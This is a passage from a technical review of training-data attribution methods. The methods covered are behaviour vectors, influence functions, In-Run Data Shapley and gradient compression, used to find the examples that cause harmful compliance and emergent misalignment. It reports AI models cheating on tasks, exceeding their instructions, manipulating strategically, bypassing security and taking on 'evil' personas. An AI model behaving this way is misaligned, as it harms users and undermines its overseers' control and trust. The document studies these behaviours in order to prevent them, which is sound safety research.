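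The method resembles projection difference but uses the rejected answer in place of the model's own. This suits DPO, which trains on the gap between the two answers. But DPO also gives less weight to pairs that the model already separates well, and the score doesn't account for this. The score also discards the length of p because it uses the cosine, so a pair whose answers barely differ can score as highly as one whose answers differ greatly.

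In the highest-scoring pairs, the preferred answer complied with a crude or explicit request and the rejected answer refused. To build the dataset, Ai2 had several models from a pool of 20 answer each prompt and had GPT-4o grade the answers against a rubric. The answer with the highest grade became the preferred one. This method makes such pairs likely, because a grader that rewards following instructions can easily give a refusal a low grade.

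Xiao and Aranguri changed the data in three ways and repeated the DPO training each time.

| Change to the data | Reduction in harmful answers | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% | The same, and a small drop in mathematics |
| Remove all pairs involving four of the 20 source models | 84% | No significant drop in mathematics |

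The first change, which removes about 8% of the data, reduced the behaviour more than removing the same number of pairs chosen by a gradient method or by a judge model that rated each answer's toxicity. When the researchers removed far fewer pairs, both alternatives did better than the behaviour vector, so the vector is better than they are at finding a large group of relevant pairs but less good at picking out the very worst.

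Swapping has a larger effect than removal because each flagged pair then trains the model to refuse. It also makes false positives more harmful, since removing a good pair only loses it, while swapping one trains the model to prefer the worse answer. Some flagged pairs are debatable. One of the top five contains a request for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, which many developers would let a model write. At the other end of the ranking, one pair rewards refusing to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme. The vector seems to capture some general willingness to comply as well as harmful compliance, which may be why removal and swapping both made the models slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

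The 84% calls for more caution because it is the best of four results, one for each ranking the researchers used to choose source models. Each ranking picked a different set of four models. The successful ranking was a variant that scored each pair by its highest similarity to any one of the 150 prompts' vectors, instead of by its similarity to their average. The intervention also removes a lot of data. If all 20 models had contributed equally, about 37% of the pairs would include an answer from at least one of the four chosen models.

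Scoring all the training data with the behaviour vector took about 12 hours on one H100 graphics processor and cost about $30. The gradient method, adapted from a technique for selecting fine-tuning data called LESS, took 128 hours and cost about $320, and the judge model cost $500. These figures exclude the cost of building the vector. To find 150 suitable prompts, Xiao and Aranguri generated 8,000 harmful requests and sampled 100 answers to each from each model, both with and without a formatting instruction. That made 3.2 million answers for a judge to score, about four times as many as the judge model scored when it rated the whole training set. A smaller search might have been enough, and the gradient method used the same 150 prompts. But the tenfold saving over the gradient method applies only once a developer knows what the behaviour is and has a good set of examples of it.

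*Where do LLM values come from* (2026) points out a limit on what such a ranking can explain. The paper applied Xiao and Aranguri's method to a later model, OLMo 3, which had begun to validate users' delusions after DPO. The highest-scoring pair rewarded complying, and the lowest-scoring pair rewarded refusing. Some pair will always rank highest, so finding one that encourages a behaviour does not explain why it outweighed the pairs that discourage it. A developer would need to know the overall effect of the dataset to explain that.

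The authors tried to predict how training on a dataset would change each of 265 values, such as intellectual property rights or luxury, by averaging the scores over the whole dataset. They based the scores on differences between answers, the loss gradient −g from the second step of Kowal and colleagues' argument, or text embeddings from a separate model. The predictions mostly correlated with how the model's values changed, and 1% of the data gave much the same predictions as all of it. Differences between answers gave the most consistent results, so this cruder approximation did at least as well as the gradient it replaces. On buggy code, text embeddings failed to predict the change in values, while activations predicted it moderately well. The authors nevertheless call their results somewhat inconclusive and suspect that their approximations are too simple. Many of the values also rise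 and fall with the model's general tendency to refuse, so some of the success may come from predicting that one tendency.

They also warn against interpreting an average score by itself. A direction can contain a generic component along which almost any dataset would push the model, so a positive average does not show that the concept will become stronger. A developer of the medical assistant would do better to compare the average with that of a similar dataset known to be sound.

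### Searching for unknown behaviours

All of these methods need a direction or a set of examples that represents the behaviour, and so a developer who already suspects it. Xiao and Aranguri also tried to find behaviours without specifying one. They took a random sample of user prompts and computed a separate behaviour vector for each, bᵢ, from the answers before and after DPO. They also computed the datapoint vectors pⱼ for a random sample of training pairs. The cosines between them form a table,

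Cᵢⱼ = cos(bᵢ, pⱼ),

with a row for each prompt and a column for each training pair. They then reordered the rows and columns with a standard clustering method, so that prompts on which the model had changed in similar ways ended up together, next to the training pairs that matched the change.

Some of the resulting groups showed innocuous changes, such as different formatting and longer replies to greetings. Others contained harmful requests that the model had refused before DPO but answered afterwards. In one of these, the matching training pairs rewarded compliance. In another, they rewarded refusal, so the model had learned the opposite of the rewarded behaviour. A person still has to read the groups and decide which are worrying. The harmful groups also mixed requests with and without formatting instructions, and Xiao and Aranguri do not claim that clustering alone would have led them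 to the specific behaviour they had already found.

This search needs a model that has finished DPO. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) look for unexpected behaviours before DPO begins. They run an SAE over the preferred and rejected answers in each pair and group features that tend to be active together. Then, for each topic in the dataset, they test whether a group of features is more active on the preferred answers than elsewhere in the data. They keep a result only if it has the same sign in two separate halves of the dataset.

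They tested the predictions by training Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs used for later OLMo models. The predicted changes in feature groups accounted for most of the variation in the actual changes (R² = 0.9). Predictions of how answers to particular kinds of prompt would change were less accurate (R² = 0.58), in part because such prompts often made up only about 0.1% of the data.

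Developers would be least likely to test for the rare cases. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a less technical account of the same work, describes a model that learned to praise users for nonsensical theories of physics, although its overall sycophancy had hardly changed. The model also learned to add links to answers on sensitive topics, and almost all of the links were invented. In both cases, the team found the responsible data, but its interventions only partly reduced the behavior.

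Bhalla and colleagues compared predicted and actual changes on prompts from Dolci itself, so the R² of 0.9 measures how well they can predict a model's answers to prompts like those it trained on. Emergent misalignment is harder to predict because it appears on prompts unlike the training data. A similar analysis of the medical assistant's dataset might show that some answers recommend unsafe doses, but it would not necessarily predict that the assistant will suggest crimes to bored users.

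## Computing attribution during training and at large scale

Unlike predictions made from the data before training, gradient methods can account for how the model changes during training if the developer computes the attribution scores during the run. Time and storage then become the main constraints.

### Three meanings of "real time"

Screening before training means scoring every example with the original model, or another reference model, and removing the worst before the first step, which can keep them out of the run entirely. But scores such as projection difference can go out of date once training begins. Screening is also impossible when the model generates its own training text. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) addresses this case.

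To score data at a checkpoint, the developer computes gradients at the saved parameters and ranks the data again. If the trait monitor raises an alarm at step 300 of the medical assistant's 625 training steps, the developer can rank all 10,000 answers using that checkpoint, return to an earlier one, drop the highest-ranked answers and resume training. This may keep the change that triggered the alarm out of the finished model, although it cannot prevent the change from occurring in the first place.

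A developer can score answers within each training step by comparing every answer in the batch with the target before the optimiser updates the parameters. The developer could then leave an answer out of that update. However, each score covers only the immediate effect of one step, so an answer that causes harm by changing what the model learns from later answers could get a low score and be kept.

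### In-Run Data Shapley

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for scoring training examples within each training step. It builds on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's payoff among its members. Each member receives the average amount the payoff rises when that member joins, across every order in which the team could assemble. If the team is a training set and the payoff is the trained model's performance, an exact calculation requires training a model on every subset of the data, and even 16 examples have 65,536 subsets.

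In-Run Data Shapley avoids the retraining in four steps.

1. Divide the run into single updates. At step t, the payoff of a subset S of the batch is the amount by which the loss on the target h would fall if only S contributed to the update.
2. Approximate that payoff as TracIn does, by η∇L(h, θₜ) · Σ ∇L(z, θₜ), summed over the examples z in S.
3. Find each example's share. Every example adds its own term to the sum, and the term is the same whichever other examples are present. Its average over all orders is therefore just η∇L(h, θₜ) · ∇L(z, θₜ).
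4. Add up the shares from every step that used the example.

The result is the score TracIn would give if it used every training step instead of a few checkpoints. The Shapley argument is a new justification for that score, and the main practical advance is the speed of the calculation.

A second-order version also includes the curvature of the target's loss, Hₕ. It subtracts

(η²/2) ∇L(z)ᵀ Hₕ Σ ∇L(zⱼ)

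from each share, where the sum covers the whole batch. This matters for duplicates. Suppose the model has one parameter, θ = 1, the target's loss is ½θ², and η is 0.1. The batch contains two copies of an answer whose gradient is 1. The update moves θ to 0.8, and the target's loss falls from 0.5 to 0.32, a drop of 0.18. The first-order method credits each copy with 0.1, which is too much in total. The second-order method credits each with 0.09, which is exactly right here. On GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the first-order estimate of a step's effect was generally within 10% of the true value and the second-order estimate within 4%. The correction covers only copies in the same batch, so 50 copies of the wrong paracetamol dose spread over 50 batches would each keep their full score.

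### Comparing two gradients without forming them

The obvious way to get these dot products is to run a separate backward pass, the computation that works back from the loss to the gradient, for every example in the batch. Wang, Mittal and colleagues found a shortcut, the "ghost dot-product". It relies on the same fact as EK-FAC: the gradient for a layer's weight matrix is the table of all products aᵢeⱼ, where a is the incoming activation and e, the error vector, is the gradient at the layer's output. The dot product of two such tables, one for each example, factors into an activation part and an error part:

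Σᵢⱼ (aᵢeⱼ)(a′ᵢe′ⱼ) = (a · a′)(e · e′).

Suppose a training answer has a = (1, 2) and e = (3, 1), and a harmful answer has a′ = (2, 1) and e′ = (1, −1). The training answer's gradient has rows (3, 1) and (6, 2), and the harmful answer's has rows (2, −2) and (1, −1). Multiplying the gradients entry by entry and adding the results gives 6 − 2 + 6 − 2 = 8. The shortcut gives a · a′ = 4 and e · e′ = 2, and their product is also 8. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, each gradient has 16.8 million entries, while the shortcut needs only two dot products between vectors of 4,096 numbers. With text, the calculation repeats for every pair of tokens, one from each example, so the shortcut saves less computation as the texts get longer.

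Ordinary training already computes both vectors. The developer adds the harmful answer to the batch, runs one backward pass over the whole batch, and calculates the scores from the resulting vectors. The developer uses the same vectors to compute the parameter update from the training answers alone, so the model does not learn the harmful answer.

Wang, Mittal and colleagues timed the method on GPT-2 with a single A100 graphics processor. First-order scoring ran at close to the speed of ordinary training, and second-order scoring took about twice as long. Both were more than 30 times faster than computing each gradient separately. About 16% of the texts in a 10-billion-token sample had negative second-order scores, meaning they raised the loss on held-out text. A new model trained without these texts reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps. The scores can therefore identify data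 that slows general learning, but this experiment did not involve harmful behaviour.

### Extending the method to Adam

The shortcut assumes the update is a plain sum of gradients. Adam also uses a running average of past gradients and divides by a measure of their recent size, so an example's contribution depends on what came before it. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the division with a linear approximation, which makes the shortcut usable again. Computing the scores while training GPT-2 kept training at 95% of its normal speed and used almost no extra memory.

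In a run trained with Adam, the Adam-based formula had a correlation of 0.999 with the measured effect of each example on one step, compared with 0.84 for the older formula. The fast approximation agreed closely with the full formula (0.98). It is less clear how much the difference between the Adam-based and older formulas matters in practice. Ding and colleagues paraphrased training texts and ranked about 1,000 texts by their contribution to each paraphrase. The original text had an average rank of 6.6 with the Adam-based formula and 150 with the older one. In Wang, Mittal and colleagues' version of this test, the original text ranked first out of about 320,000 with the older formula. In a sentiment classification test, accuracy was 87.2% after removing the 20% of the data with the lowest Adam-based scores and 86.8% after removing a random 20%, a difference of about three of the 872 test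 sentences.

### The target has to exist before training

The main limitation of both versions for safety is that developers must choose the target before the first training step. The medical assistant's developer could write harmful answers about drug doses in advance, but would probably not think to write one that tells a bored user to commit crimes.

A concept direction might cover more cases than a list of harmful answers. The shortcut works for any quantity whose gradient a backward pass can compute, including the projection v · a(x) that the trait monitor measures. A developer could add some of the monitor's neutral prompts to each batch and calculate which answers were lowering the harmlessness reading at that step. Neither In-Run study tried this. Adding 16 prompts to a batch of 16 answers of similar length would roughly double the computation.

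Alternatively, a developer can save enough information to choose the target later. Wang, Mittal and colleagues suggest saving checkpoints and approximating the scores from them, which amounts to ordinary TracIn. In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) instead store a compressed vector for each example. A developer who later discovers a bad behaviour can then score each example by taking the dot product of its stored vector and the behaviour's gradient.

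### Why scores go stale

Those stored vectors come from a different definition of influence, which depends on when the model saw an example. Wang, Song and colleagues ask how the finished model would differ if one example had been left out of one particular step s, with every later batch unchanged. For plain gradient descent over T steps, the increase in the target's loss is approximately

ηₛ ∇L(h, θ_T)ᵀ (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) … (I − ηₛ₊₁Hₛ₊₁) ∇L(z, θₛ),

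where Hₖ is the curvature of the loss on batch k. Each later step multiplies the example's effect by 1 − ηc along a direction with curvature c. If ηc is 0.1, only 0.5% of the effect survives 50 further steps. If ηc is 0.001, about 95% survives. An early answer therefore loses influence when later answers teach the model the same thing, and keeps it when they do not. Everything in the formula except the target's gradient is independent of the target, which is why it can go into storage.

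In a small digit classifier, these scores correlated well with the effects of actually leaving an image out, whereas influence functions correlated very weakly. Wang, Song and colleagues then applied the scores to the open model Pythia-410M as it trained on 1% of a large text collection. Examples from a brief period at the start strongly influenced the finished model. Influence then fell and stayed low for a long stretch before rising gradually towards the end. Choosing better data only in the early and late periods, which made up less than half of the run, improved the model about as much as choosing it throughout. The early peak comes from the large, rapidly shrinking gradients of a newly initialised model, so it may not appear during fine-tuning.

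In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that one example's influence on another can also change sign during training. They measured influence by checking whether the losses on two examples rise and fall together across many slightly altered copies of a checkpoint. In a small network learning to classify living things, training on "dog" at first helped with "sparrow", because the network was learning to separate animals from plants. Later it hurt, because the network was learning to separate mammals from birds. Retraining without "dog" produced the same pattern. Removing an example only during the period when its influence peaked had a larger effect than removing it at other times.

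They explain the peaks by a transition between two solutions. If a share p of the altered copies has learned a new distinction and the rest have not, the covariance between two examples' losses gains a term proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the copies are evenly split and about 0.01 when 99% of them share the same solution. The term is largest for examples on which the two solutions differ most. In Pythia models, the influence between tokens that repeat an earlier pattern in the text grew for about 30,000 steps and then declined, consistent with other researchers' findings about the circuit that copies such patterns. The influence between opening and closing brackets changed sign early in training.

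If misalignment also develops through a transition, a ranking computed at step 50 could be wrong by step 300, and summing scores over the whole run could hide an example whose influence reversed during training. This is only a possibility, because Lee and colleagues studied grammar and text structure during pretraining, not misalignment. Scores computed within each step are at least up to date when the developer receives them.

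### Compressing gradients

Scoring at checkpoints and answering later questions both require storing or recomputing a gradient for every example. For a model with 7 billion parameters, one gradient takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so storing the gradients for a million examples would take about 14 petabytes.

Random projection shortens a gradient by multiplying it by a fixed random matrix, which preserves dot products on average. LoGRA, a method from 2024, does this for each layer by projecting the activations and the error vectors separately, before they form a gradient. Projecting each to 32 dimensions reduces a layer's gradient from 16.8 million numbers to a 32-by-32 table of 1,024. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses the table further by approximating it as the product of two vectors, u and v, with 64 numbers in total. The dot product of two compressed gradients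 is then (u · u′)(v · v′), the same factoring that the ghost dot-product uses.

In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, this second compression kept only 31 to 39% of the table's squared size, but it saves so much space that a developer can start with a larger table. LoRIF also approximates the curvature correction by keeping only the directions in which curvature is greatest and treating the rest as flat.

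Li, Le and colleagues compared methods on GPT-2 by the linear datamodeling score, which checks predictions against retrained models.

| Method | Score | Storage | Time for 487 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.39 | 2 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoRIF, large | 0.34 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
| LoGRA | 0.31 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| LoRIF, compact | 0.21 | 17 GiB | 26 seconds |
| Projected dot product | 0.06 | 575 GiB | 210 seconds |
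| Activation similarity | 0.01 | 0.3 GiB | 0.15 seconds |

EK-FAC is the most accurate, but it recomputes every training gradient for each new batch of targets. The dot product's poor result matters for screening because curvature can change the ranking of examples as well as their scores. Reddy and colleagues drop LoRIF's curvature correction, reasoning that they need only a ranking. The dot product's disadvantage was smaller on OLMo 3's fine-tuning data, where Li, Le and colleagues took one training step on the top-ranked examples and measured how much more probable the target answer became. Its probability rose by 0.41 percentage points with dot products, 0.55 with LoGRA, and 0.99 with LoRIF using its larger table.

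The largest model in these tests was Apertus, with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. Building the index of compressed gradients took 186 to 200 hours on two H200 graphics processors, and each batch of 1,000 targets then took 4 to 14 minutes. Retraining such a model to check the scores would have been too expensive, so the evidence at this size comes from the single-step test and from a judge model's ratings of relevance. The speeds for In-Run Data Shapley and its Adam version, which score examples inside each training step, come from a much smaller model, GPT-2, with 124 million parameters.

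### What a million examples would cost

LoRIF's larger configuration took 72 hours on one H200 to index OLMo 3's 2.2 million examples, each cut to 1,024 tokens. At that rate, indexing a million examples would take about 33 GPU-hours and 294 GiB of storage, and each batch of 1,000 targets would take about three and a half minutes. The estimates below assume that a GPU-hour costs $3 and that a training pass takes as long as an indexing pass.

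| When the scoring happens | Extra GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Once, before training | 33 | $100 |
| At 20 checkpoints, all examples each time | 650 | $2,000 |
| Inside each training step | 2 | $5 |

The last row assumes that the 5% slowdown measured on GPT-2 also holds for a model more than 50 times larger, with only a few targets. Screening can take less compute than the first row shows. Reddy and colleagues used about 8 GPU-hours for a similar number of examples by running the backward pass through only the last four blocks. For a 70-billion-parameter model, one indexing pass would take about 105 GPU-hours, even with examples cut to 512 tokens.

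None of these sums is large for a company that trains language models, but the delay may matter more than the price. One pass over the medical assistant's 10,000 answers would take about 20 minutes, roughly as long as the fine-tuning run on the same hardware. A developer who rescored every answer at every checkpoint would spend nearly all the time scoring. It makes more sense to run a low-compute monitor throughout training and pause for one scoring pass when it raises an alarm.

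### Use by laboratories

The AI company Anthropic has described parts of such a process in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. Two sets of notes on the card, *Section 4b* and *White-Box Interpretability*, summarise how it monitored the model's internals during training. An automated pipeline periodically sampled transcripts from post-training and flagged those with unusually strong activation of SAE features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (getting a high reward without doing the task as intended). It found episodes of strategic manipulation and of bypassing security. The pipeline monitors features in a production run, but it does not estimate which training examples changed the model.

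Anthropic also investigated why some misaligned actions became more common during post-training. Cheating on tasks and exceeding the user's instructions increased most, while deception and destructive actions became somewhat less common. The researchers found it hard to link these changes to particular features, partly because a feature's effect on behaviour often changed during training. They traced some behaviours to training data, using methods as simple as searching the data for key phrases or commands from the behaviour. Text search works when the data directly rewards something close to the bad behaviour, as it seems to have done here. It would not find the cause when the data and the behaviour have little text in common, such as when training on insecure code leads a model to give advice about crime.

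In other work, Anthropic learned which data matters by changing the training and measuring the result. For example, adding tool definitions and more varied system prompts to its harmlessness training substantially reduced misaligned behaviour in agents, even though the tools were not useful for the requests. This method measures the effect of a whole kind of training environment, but it requires another training run and does not rank individual examples. Anthropic also reported finding errors in its training and monitoring processes while developing Mythos Preview.

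There appears to be no public account of a laboratory using gradient-based attribution to monitor a production training run in progress. Laboratories may do this without publishing it, but the evidence that the method works comes from research models and from data that outsiders can examine.

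## Which examples cause emergent misalignment

Researchers who study emergent misalignment usually sort training data only into good and bad. Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI tested whether some bad examples do more damage than others. They ranked pieces of bad advice by estimated influence, retrained models on different parts of the ranking, and measured how misaligned each model became.

### Ranking and retraining

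The experiments used three datasets of wrong advice, about cars, careers and education, which Wang and colleagues had generated with GPT-4o. Each dataset has 6,000 examples, and Paulo and colleagues trained on 5,900 of them. In most experiments, they fine-tuned the SFT version of OLMo 3 7B with LoRA for one pass through a dataset, or about 370 steps of 16 examples.

The misalignment test had 44 questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what the worst things about humans are, and the model answered each one ten times. A judge model, Qwen 3 32B, scored every answer from 0 (totally misaligned) to 9 (totally aligned), and a score below 3 counted as misaligned. Before fine-tuning, more than 95% of the model's answers were aligned. The weights for the attribution target also come from these scores, and EK-FAC or gradient cosine similarity estimates each training example's influence on that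 target.

The target was built from the test questions, but the ranking seems to work for other questions too. Targets built from half of the questions worked about as well on the full set, and a target built only from questions about safety also helped predict answers about the model's worldview.

For each filtered dataset, the researchers trained 12 models, combining four random initialisations of the LoRA matrices with three data orders. They compared influence with the safety classifier WildGuard. These are the approximate results for career advice, with influence estimated by EK-FAC.

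| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Random | 45% |
| Most influential | 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | 45% |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | 47% |

Removing the most influential fifth of the examples reduced misalignment only a little, probably because the data is so redundant. That left 4,720 examples, 16 times as many as the 295 that can misalign the model by themselves. Training on a small part of the data is therefore a more sensitive test of the ranking. When the researchers trained on 5% of the examples, the misalignment rate ranged from about 20% to 60%, depending on which 5% they chose. Even a random 5% gave a slightly higher rate than the full dataset.

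The model stayed mostly aligned when trained on only 1% of the data (59 examples), partly because training was so short. When the researchers repeated the examples to match the length of a full run, the most influential 1% caused most of the misalignment that the full dataset did, while the least influential 1% barely increased misalignment.

These results could also arise if a few examples strongly increased misalignment, a few counteracted it, and the rest had about the same effect. To check, Paulo and colleagues divided the ranking into ten equal parts and trained on each separately. Compared with a random tenth, the most influential tenth raised the misalignment rate by about 20 percentage points and the least influential tenth lowered it by about 20. Across the whole ranking, the rate tended to fall as influence fell, though not at every step. WildGuard's scores gave a similar but mostly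 weaker trend, and an example's length or training loss had almost no predictive value. Kowal and colleagues also found that bad examples of the same kind differ in their effect.

### What the influential examples look like

One of the most influential examples is advice to a digital strategist to avoid all courses and post on social media at random. Another is a suggestion to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the least influential examples is a reply to a software engineer with 14 years of experience who asked for advanced courses in agile methods. The reply recommends a free course for beginners, which is useless to the engineer but hardly malicious.

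Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate the examples for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and overconfidence. Influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but the correlations were moderate. Choosing training data by these ratings changed misalignment less than choosing it by influence, so the ratings do not capture whatever makes an example influential.

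Wang and colleagues, however, found that subtly incorrect advice caused slightly more misalignment in GPT-4o, on average, than obviously incorrect advice. The grading may explain part of this difference. Their grader classed absurd and satirical answers as incoherent, and models trained on obviously incorrect advice gave more such answers. Paulo and colleagues' judge rated only alignment, so it could count an absurd answer as misaligned.

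Some of the influence may also reflect how well an example teaches the narrow task. Models trained on the least influential fifth of examples gave bad career advice slightly less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for models trained on the full dataset, so they had learned the narrow task less well too.

In ordinary text, an example's topic, difficulty and style vary together, so they are hard to separate. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) instead trains models from scratch on an artificial dataset, where researchers can vary topic similarity, task difficulty and pretraining data independently. According to Paulo and colleagues' summary of this work, a harmful example's effect depends on the structure of the dataset and on how hard the task is for the model.

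### Harmful content and harmful effect

WildGuard correctly labelled every example in the bad-advice datasets as unsafe, so those labels could not help choose between them. Its finer scores might be a poor measure of how bad the advice is, although in Paulo and colleagues' equal mix of good and bad advice, it identified the bad advice almost perfectly, and better than EK-FAC did.

For each method, the researchers then removed the 20% of this mixture that it ranked worst. Everything WildGuard removed was bad advice, while about 4% of what EK-FAC removed was good advice. But the models retrained after EK-FAC's filtering were slightly less misaligned than those retrained after WildGuard's. Because the difference is small, it is safer to conclude only that WildGuard's better classification gave it no advantage.

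This is possible because a content classifier estimates whether an answer is harmful to the person who reads it, while an influence score estimates how training on that answer will change the model's answers to other people. If bad advice has almost no effect on the model, a good influence method should rank it near the harmless examples, even though this lowers the method's AUROC for recognising bad advice.

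Suppose that 200 of the medical assistant's 1,000 dangerous answers each contribute 5 units of misalignment and the other 800 contribute 1 unit each. If we assume for simplicity that these effects add up, the total is 1,800 units. The developer removes 200 of the answers.

| Method | Strong answers removed | Weak answers removed | Sound answers removed | Misalignment removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
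| Perfect content classifier | 40 | 160 | 0 | 360 units (20%) |
| Influence scores with some errors | 150 | 40 | 10 | 790 units (44%) |

The classifier makes no mistakes, but it chooses which dangerous answers to remove at random. If the developer could remove 1,000 answers, the perfect classifier would be the better method because it would remove all the dangerous ones. The medical assistant's developer can easily do without a tenth of the data, so a content classifier is the sensible place to start. Influence scores are more useful when there is too much bad data to discard, or when the damaging examples look harmless.

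Other comparisons don't consistently favour either approach. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tested filtering on UltraChat, a set of ordinary conversations that had already passed OpenAI's fine-tuning filter. Removing the examples its method predicted would cause misalignment gave the best result on a multiple-choice test in three of four models and tied with a content classifier in the fourth. By contrast, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) found in *IF-Guide* that standard influence functions were ineffective at finding harmful training records, and had to adapt them to reduce toxicity. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a language-model judge also did best on a mix of emergent-misalignment and benign data.

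### Using another model's scores

A developer could save a lot of computation by scoring data with a small model and using the ranking to filter data for a larger one. To test whether influence carries over between models, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned ten more models from the Qwen and Llama families, with about 1 to 14 billion parameters, and all of them became misaligned. In each case, removing the most influential fifth of the data, as ranked by the model's own scores, produced a better-aligned model than removing the least influential fifth.

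The rankings differed between models. For advice about cars, the rank correlation between two models' scores was mostly 0.3 to 0.6, and for careers and education, some correlations were negative. Two runs of the same model with different random seeds had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85, so random variation explains only part of the disagreement.

Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores still changed the model's misalignment, but generally by less than filtering with OLMo's own scores. Retraining Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. Scores from models in the same family were not clearly better substitutes, and scores could transfer well from one model size to another but poorly in the other direction.

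Earlier work was more encouraging about using small models in place of large ones for data attribution. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models of different sizes on ten different datasets. Changing the dataset affected the losses of a 57-million-parameter model and a 760-million-parameter model similarly, though the smaller one used 175 times less computation. In image classifiers, attribution scores from networks up to 1,000 times smaller predicted the large network's losses nearly as well as its own scores did. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) also found that substitute models work when their architecture resembles the target's, but that scores can be much less accurate when it doesn't, even if the models are similar in size.

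In both of these studies, the substitute and the target learned from the same data. OLMo, Qwen and Llama were pretrained on different data, which may be why the same bad advice affected them differently. This can't be the whole explanation, because models within a family presumably share much of their pretraining data, and transfer between them was still unreliable. For the medical assistant, scores from a small open model would be a reasonable first screen, but they would probably help less than scores computed on the assistant itself.

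### Tracing persona features to pretraining documents

Pretraining may also explain why fine-tuning on bad advice has such broad effects. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many personas from its pretraining text, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a malicious persona because a stronger persona makes all of those answers more probable at once, but the persona also affects the model's answers on other subjects. The pretraining documents that taught the model the persona would then be part of the cause.

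In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues looked for such documents. They started with SAE features that became more active after fine-tuning on harmful medical, legal or security advice, and chose 126 whose descriptions suggested a link to misalignment. They then added each feature's direction to an aligned model's activations. About a fifth of the features caused misaligned answers, whereas randomly chosen features almost never did. The strongest feature, found in Gemma 3 27B, responds to prompts meant to turn the assistant "evil". Adding its direction made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice.

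For 23 of these features, the researchers ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated the feature on average. Some features responded most to descriptions of fictional villains, often from fan sites. Others responded to text about domination and coercive control, including first-person accounts of abuse. Features for sarcasm responded to mocking, cynical writing on many subjects, so a filter based on topic would miss much of it.

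The documents came from OLMo 3's pretraining data, but the models were versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen. Their pretraining data is not public, so nobody knows whether they trained on these documents. The ranking shows what kind of text activates a feature, but it does not estimate how training on that text would change the model.

Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on two datasets made from the documents. For the first, GPT-4o-mini removed web clutter but kept the original content and tone, and another model wrote a matching user prompt. For the second, GPT-4o-mini used each document only as inspiration for a new question and answer. The following results are for Gemma 3 27B with 1,000 examples and the same learning rate throughout.

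| Training data | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written, high activation | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| Human-written, random | 1.7% | 37.1% |
| Model-written from high-activation documents | 10.4% | 9.6% |
| Model-written from random documents | 4.0% | 8.8% |

The human-written documents mostly made the model incoherent. The model-written questions and answers caused more misalignment with much less incoherence, and they also caused misalignment across models. Up to 10.8% of Gemma 2's answers were misaligned after it was trained on question-answer pairs based on documents that activated Gemma 3's feature.

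Wang and colleagues got a similar result with human-written data, including vulnerable code and wrong mathematics. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only when it also became incoherent, and the toxic persona feature stayed mostly inactive. Having GPT-4o lightly rewrite the data reduced both the misalignment and the incoherence, so a model's phrasing does not cause misalignment by itself. Model-written examples may differ in effect because they show an assistant giving harmful answers, while a story about a villain does not. This would fit Li and colleagues' finding that the same bad content causes very different amounts of misalignment depending on its format. Vetter and colleagues leave open whether format or phrasing matters more.

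Their comparison with random documents suggests that content matters too. Across two models and two learning rates, the odds of a misaligned answer were about 2.3 times as high when the pairs came from high-activation documents. But each condition used a single training run, and only one of the four comparisons was statistically significant by itself. The researchers had also used language models to select high-activation documents with more harmful content but had not filtered the random documents this way, so some of the difference may come from that selection and not from the persona features.

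Li and colleagues doubt that a general persona explains emergent misalignment. After they fine-tuned four models on insecure code, answers tended to be more harmful when the prompt was closer to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.75 between distance and harmfulness. When they instead instructed the original models to be evil, the average correlation was −0.08, and its sign varied between models. The fine-tuned models thus did not behave as if they had adopted an evil character everywhere. This doesn't rule out persona features as part of the mechanism, since fine-tuning could strengthen a feature mainly on prompts that resemble the training data.

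### Changing the pretraining data

The direct way to test whether pretraining documents cause misalignment is to change them and train again. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this for text about AI systems in *Alignment Pretraining*, using 6.9-billion-parameter models. They tested each model on scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned action, so choosing at random would give a misalignment rate of 50%.

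| Pretraining data | Scenarios related to the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Pretraining documents can therefore affect alignment, although this experiment concerned text about AI, not text about villains or domination in general. Adding stories of misaligned AI had only a small effect, and none on the other scenarios. After SFT and DPO, the model that had seen these stories was less misaligned than the model with unchanged data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to remove in later training. Documents that raise misalignment in a pretrained model may lower it in the finished assistant, so an attribution score computed before post-training could have the wrong sign.

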